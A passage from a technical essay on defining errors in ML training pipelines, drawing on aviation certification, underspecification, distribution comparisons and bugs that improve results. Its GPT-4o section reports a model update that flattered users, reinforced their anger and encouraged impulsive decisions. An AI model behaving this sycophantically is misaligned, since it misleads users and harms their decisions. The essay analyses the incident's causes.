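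A sound rule can stop applying when somebody invents a new method. Gwardys' test that examples in a batch do not affect one another fails on CLIP, a model that learns by comparing every image in a batch with every caption. Local SGD reduces communication between GPUs by letting each one train its own copy of the weights for many steps before the program averages them. The rule that would have caught BLOOM's drift would raise an alarm at nearly every step of such a run, although the developers intended the copies to drift. They would need a different rule requiring the copies to be equal immediately after each averaging.

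## Defining an error by its effect on the trained model

New training methods can make a rule about weights or gradients obsolete, but they don't change what the finished model is for. A pedestrian detector has to detect pedestrians whether or not the weights of its copies diverged during training. One could therefore call something an error only if it makes the trained model fail its requirements. A safety assessor who took this view could examine only the trained model and ignore the training pipeline.

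### Verifying the output instead of the tool

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has a rule of this kind. It requires qualification only for a tool that replaces or automates required work and whose output nobody verifies. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, applied the rule to training. Their work was a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops software for autonomous flight.

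Cima and colleagues treat the training software and hardware as a tool much like a compiler, which could introduce an error into the aircraft because its output ends up there. The requirements for such tools might be impossible to meet, because GPU makers keep their drivers secret, TensorFlow had more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021, and a developer who rents cloud machines can't easily confirm what they executed. But developers also test the trained model extensively, and Cima and colleagues think this might change the requirements for the tool itself. ISO 26262 uses similar logic when it rates a tool TCL1 because later checks will catch its mistakes.

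Statistical theory gives this idea some support. Leaving out constant factors, one classical bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on n known examples by at most

√{[d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)] / n}

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures the variety of functions that networks of this design can represent. The formula has no term for the optimizer, the learning rate or the number of steps. A program with a wrong gradient still produces a network of the same design, so the bound applies to that network too.

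For large networks the bound is too loose to be useful. With d at 1 million and n at 100 million, it allows a difference of 23 percentage points. A separate test set gives a much tighter bound. If n test examples had no influence on training, the true error rate exceeds the test error rate by more than √[log(1/δ) / (2n)] with probability at most δ. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.01, that margin is 1.5 percentage points, whatever bugs the pipeline contained.

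Both results assume that the examples are a random sample of the conditions the network will encounter in use. The second also assumes that training never used the test images, and an error in the pipeline can make that assumption false. Testing the model can replace trust in the tool only if the tests don't rely on the same tool.

### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". In the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA asks developers to test how the trained model responds to disturbances such as sensor noise, how it performs in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and whether its results on test data support the performance they expect on new data. They test the model again on the aircraft's computer after converting it to run there. They should also assess how differences between the training platform and the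 aircraft's platform could affect the model, unless they verify all the model's properties on the aircraft's platform.

The concept paper does address training in part. One objective is to analyse the learning algorithm's stability, for example when some training examples change or the starting weights differ. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, also states that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. It suggests that tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. This suggestion concerns AI-based tools that aviation organisations use, but the reasoning also applies to training software.

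The aviation industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE (2026), the European standards body, describes it as the first international standard of its kind. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before the model goes into service, and excludes aviation's two most critical development assurance levels, A and B. The slides describe the approach as performance-based and treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They don't mention training tools, so it is unclear from them what the standard will require of a training pipeline.

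The standard is late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027.

EASA's own rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had still not responded to them in September, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also drafted a third issue of its concept paper, which extends it to reinforcement learning.

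### Requirements for a narrow detector

Judging a pipeline by the model it produces works best when the model has one well-defined job. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) gives an invented example from aerial refuelling, in which a network must find the receiving aircraft in a camera image and draw a box around it. The requirements name the F-15 and F-16 and limit the background to sea and desert under clear or cloudy skies. The network must still work when the refuelling boom hides part of the aircraft. Four lighting conditions must each make up a quarter of the main data sets, and the network must reach a minimum accuracy on a designated test set.

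Under the accuracy measure, a predicted box is correct only if its overlap with the true box reaches a threshold. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the score is an average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

Suppose a bug in data preparation shifts every box in the training labels two pixels to the right, and the network learns to reproduce the shift. For a distant aircraft whose box is 10 by 10 pixels, the predicted and correct boxes share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67 and the prediction passes only four of the ten thresholds. For a close aircraft whose box is 200 by 200, the overlap is 39,600/40,400, or 0.98, which passes all ten.

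Under this definition, whether the shifted labels count as an error depends on the test set. They don't count if it contains mostly close aircraft, because the model meets its requirement, but they do if it contains mostly distant ones. If the faulty program also prepared the test labels, the model would get a perfect score at any distance. An engineer who compared a few labels with their images would call the shift an error in all three cases.

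The definition is also too broad. A model can miss its target because the network is too small, the training set has too few cloudy mornings, or the target was unrealistic, and none of these involves a discrepancy in anything the pipeline computed. In the safety standards' terms, the definition describes a failure rather than an error.

This may not matter much in aviation. An authority approving one finished detector mainly needs to know whether it is good enough, and strong tests can show this even if nobody knows how the labels were prepared. But the approval applies only to that set of weights. The shifted labels remain in the pipeline, and the next model has to pass every test again.

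Rare failures are also hard to detect by testing. To show with 99% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one image in a million, a developer needs about 4.6 million independent test images with no failures. In its concept paper, EASA asks for an evaluation that covers all pairs of operating parameters. But ten parameters with four values each give 720 pairs of values and more than a million full combinations, so a test of every pair might miss a failure that occurs only on a cloudy morning over the desert with the boom in view.

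### Models that pass the same test

Two networks can get the same score on a test and still behave differently on inputs the test doesn't cover. Suppose the one-weight network has a second input and a second weight, so that it predicts w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂. If the two inputs are always equal in the training data, any weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts at (1, 0) reaches (1.5, 0.5) in one step, and one that starts at (0, 1) reaches (0.5, 1.5). Both networks score perfectly on any test set in which the inputs are equal, but on the inputs 3 and 1, the first predicts 5 and the second predicts 3.

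In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The classifiers' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test images but varied many times more on pixelated ones. Models for detecting eye disease showed a similar pattern on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

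Language models can differ even more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

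If the requirements included only the standard test, all 100 runs were free of errors. The worst runs would contain errors if somebody later added a requirement about swapped sentences, even though the program did the same thing in every run. A developer can add that requirement once the problem is known. A patient team might think of most such cases in advance for the refuelling detector, but a general-purpose language model accepts any text and has no comparable list of operating conditions. No set of tests could verify its output completely, so the pipeline that trained it cannot qualify for aviation's exemption for verified output.

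### Comparing distributions of models

Correct runs end in different models, so one could judge a pipeline by all the models it might produce. On this view, the intended recipe gives each possible model a probability, and an error is anything that changes those probabilities.

Let A be any set of models, such as all detectors that miss more than 1% of pedestrians at night. Write Q(A) for the probability that a correct run of the recipe, with a randomly chosen seed, ends in A, and P(A) for the same probability with the actual pipeline. The largest disagreement is

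D(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

which statisticians call the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never produce the same model. If 2% of correct runs and 10% of actual runs end in a detector that misses too many pedestrians at night, D is at least 0.08. The pipeline contains an error if D exceeds some tolerance ε, which may be zero.

The models here are functions, so two runs that differ only in the order in which they store the same units produce the same model. Adding numbers in a different order may lead to slightly different distributions, and the developers can accept any of them as Q. Because Q comes from the intended algorithm, this definition avoids the circularity of listing every function that some correct run might reach, but it needs the algorithm as a reference and can't replace it.

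### A swapped seed

A bug might swap two seeds, so that a developer who asks for 42 gets 43 and vice versa. If the developer picks seeds at random, every model is as likely as before, so D is 0 and there is no error. If the developer always uses 42, the intended distribution contains a single model and the pipeline produces a different one, so D is 1, the largest possible value. The swap is therefore an error only if the developer specified a particular seed. An auditor replaying the run would object to the swap in both cases.

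A swap is more dangerous when one seed chooses the starting weights and the other chooses which tenth of the images to set aside for testing. Suppose the training program swaps these seeds but the evaluation program doesn't. Training then sets aside a different tenth, so on average 90% of the evaluation's test images were in the training data. If both seeds are random, every split is as likely as before, so the distribution of models hasn't changed. But the test result is worthless as evidence of how the model performs on new images. The definition can cover this case only if P and Q describe the model together with its test set, because the bug affects the relation between them.

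### Bugs that help

Under this definition, a bug that improves the model counts as an error because it shifts the distribution, although it would not count under a definition based only on failed requirements. One could count only shifts that make the model worse, but deciding what is worse would mean relying on the requirements again, with all their gaps.

Undocumented improvements can mislead researchers about why a method works. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO, the reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies, with its predecessor TRPO. It found that most of PPO's advantage in simulated robot tasks came from nine smaller techniques in the standard PPO code, such as rescaling rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Earlier descriptions had left these techniques out or treated them as minor details, and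 researchers generally credited PPO's better results to the way it limits the size of each update. A programmer who implemented only the main algorithm would have followed that algorithm more faithfully but got a worse result.

In a more recent case, wrong rewards appeared to help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 points when rewards were based on correct answers. Random rewards helped models from other families much less. The researchers randomized the rewards deliberately, but a bug that scrambled a grading program's output would have had the same effect. A team that required only a 15-point gain would have accepted the model and missed the bug.

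Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found signs that Qwen2.5 had already seen many MATH-500 problems during its earlier training. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the model. So the random rewards would count as helpful or useless depending on the benchmark. But we can tell without a benchmark that a grader that ignores the answer departs from a recipe that rewards right answers.

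Some bugs seem harmless only because of the current settings. With a learning rate of 0.1, the missing average in the one-weight program makes practically no difference to the result, so D is close to zero, but at 0.3 it ruins the run. Since ISO 26262 classifies each use of a tool separately, one could reasonably call the pipeline error-free at the lower rate. Most engineers would still fix the line, because somebody will eventually change the learning rate.

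### Effects smaller than chance

Suppose a bug lowers a model's average score by a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the distance between the score distributions with and without the bug is about 0.04. If the bug is as likely to be present as not, the best possible guess about its presence from one run's score would be right only 52% of the time. By the calculation used for MLPerf's convergence points, detecting the bug with 80% probability takes about 1,570 runs with it and as many without it. The two arithmetic faults that Tran and Dang found probably had even smaller effects.

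If ε is zero, such a bug is an error, though almost nobody could detect it by looking at results. If ε is 0.05, one such bug is acceptable, but two bugs of this size that act in the same direction give a distance of about 0.08, which exceeds the tolerance. Comparing a single step with the formula can reveal either bug immediately, regardless of how much the final scores vary.

An average can also hide an important change. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that on some tasks the scores of models trained with different random seeds form two clusters, one for models that have learned the skill and one for models that haven't. A bug could make successful models rarer without affecting how well they perform, and a developer with only one run wouldn't notice if that run succeeded.

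### Why nobody can sample frontier models

A team can estimate both distributions for a small network by training it hundreds of times, but this is impossible for the largest models. Detecting a 3% slowdown in MLPerf's small task takes 108 runs in total, and 108 runs as long as BLOOM's would occupy its 384 GPUs for more than 31 years.

With enough money, developers could repeat the actual pipeline to get samples from P, but samples from Q require a correct pipeline, and if they knew they had one, they could use it. From a single run, they can recognise an error only when the result is one that a correct pipeline would almost never produce.

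Developers can sample smaller models instead, but then they have to assume that a bug affects small and large models alike, which was not true of the faulty loss routine at Cerebras. They can also repeat only the last stage of training from one checkpoint, as they often do when comparing fine-tuning methods. This shows how the results of that stage vary for that checkpoint, but not the effect of errors made earlier.

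### The GPT-4o update

A model can also turn out badly when nobody has reported a defect in its training pipeline. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from its standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour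 was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

If an error is whatever makes a model fail its requirements, this was one. OpenAI's published rules for its models already told them not to be sycophantic. But if the software carried out the recipe, then P equals Q and there was no error in the distribution. A perfect implementation would have produced the same kind of model. The training objective had departed from its purpose, which is a level above anything the software could get right or wrong. (A bug may have contributed without anyone finding it. OpenAI's account doesn't mention one, which is weak evidence that there was none.)

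### Functional insufficiency

In a car, the cause of such harm would be classed as a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, published in 2022. Some insufficiencies are gaps in the specification, as when nobody required a detector to recognise people in wheelchairs. Others are limits of performance, as when a camera can't detect objects against a low sun. An insufficiency may do no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, which for the camera could be a pedestrian in front of a setting sun.

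The vocabulary of ISO 21448 fits the GPT-4o update well, although the standard doesn't apply to chatbots. The rewards gave too little weight to something OpenAI wanted, and the triggering condition was a user seeking approval.

Using a separate term for failures that don't come from a faulty training run helps engineers find the cause, even though a pedestrian is in the same danger either way. Suppose a detector misses people in the dark because its training data contained hardly any night scenes. If this were called an "error", engineers would look for the cause in the training run. They could replay the run, prove that the code follows the algorithm and compare it with a second implementation, and every check would pass. The detector needs more night scenes, or a rule that keeps the car from relying on it after dark.

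Defining errors this way would also distort the tool's record. Suppose a pipeline has trained 20 detectors, of which three failed because of missing night scenes and one because of shifted labels. For confidence from use under ISO 26262, the relevant number of malfunctions is one. Counting all four would attribute the data collectors' decisions to the software. It would also let a team improve the tool's record by weakening the detectors' requirements, without changing the code.

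A team that blames every disappointing model on the limits of machine learning makes the opposite mistake, which is at least as tempting, and will carry its bugs into the next model. To tell bugs from limits, engineers have to ask whether a correct implementation of the same recipe would have produced the same weakness. Comparing distributions helps answer this, even with only a few small runs. Hugging Face did this with SmolLM3 and found that a smaller version improved without the split layers, so at least part of the weakness came from the software. If the smaller version had done just as badly, the recipe would have been the more likely cause.
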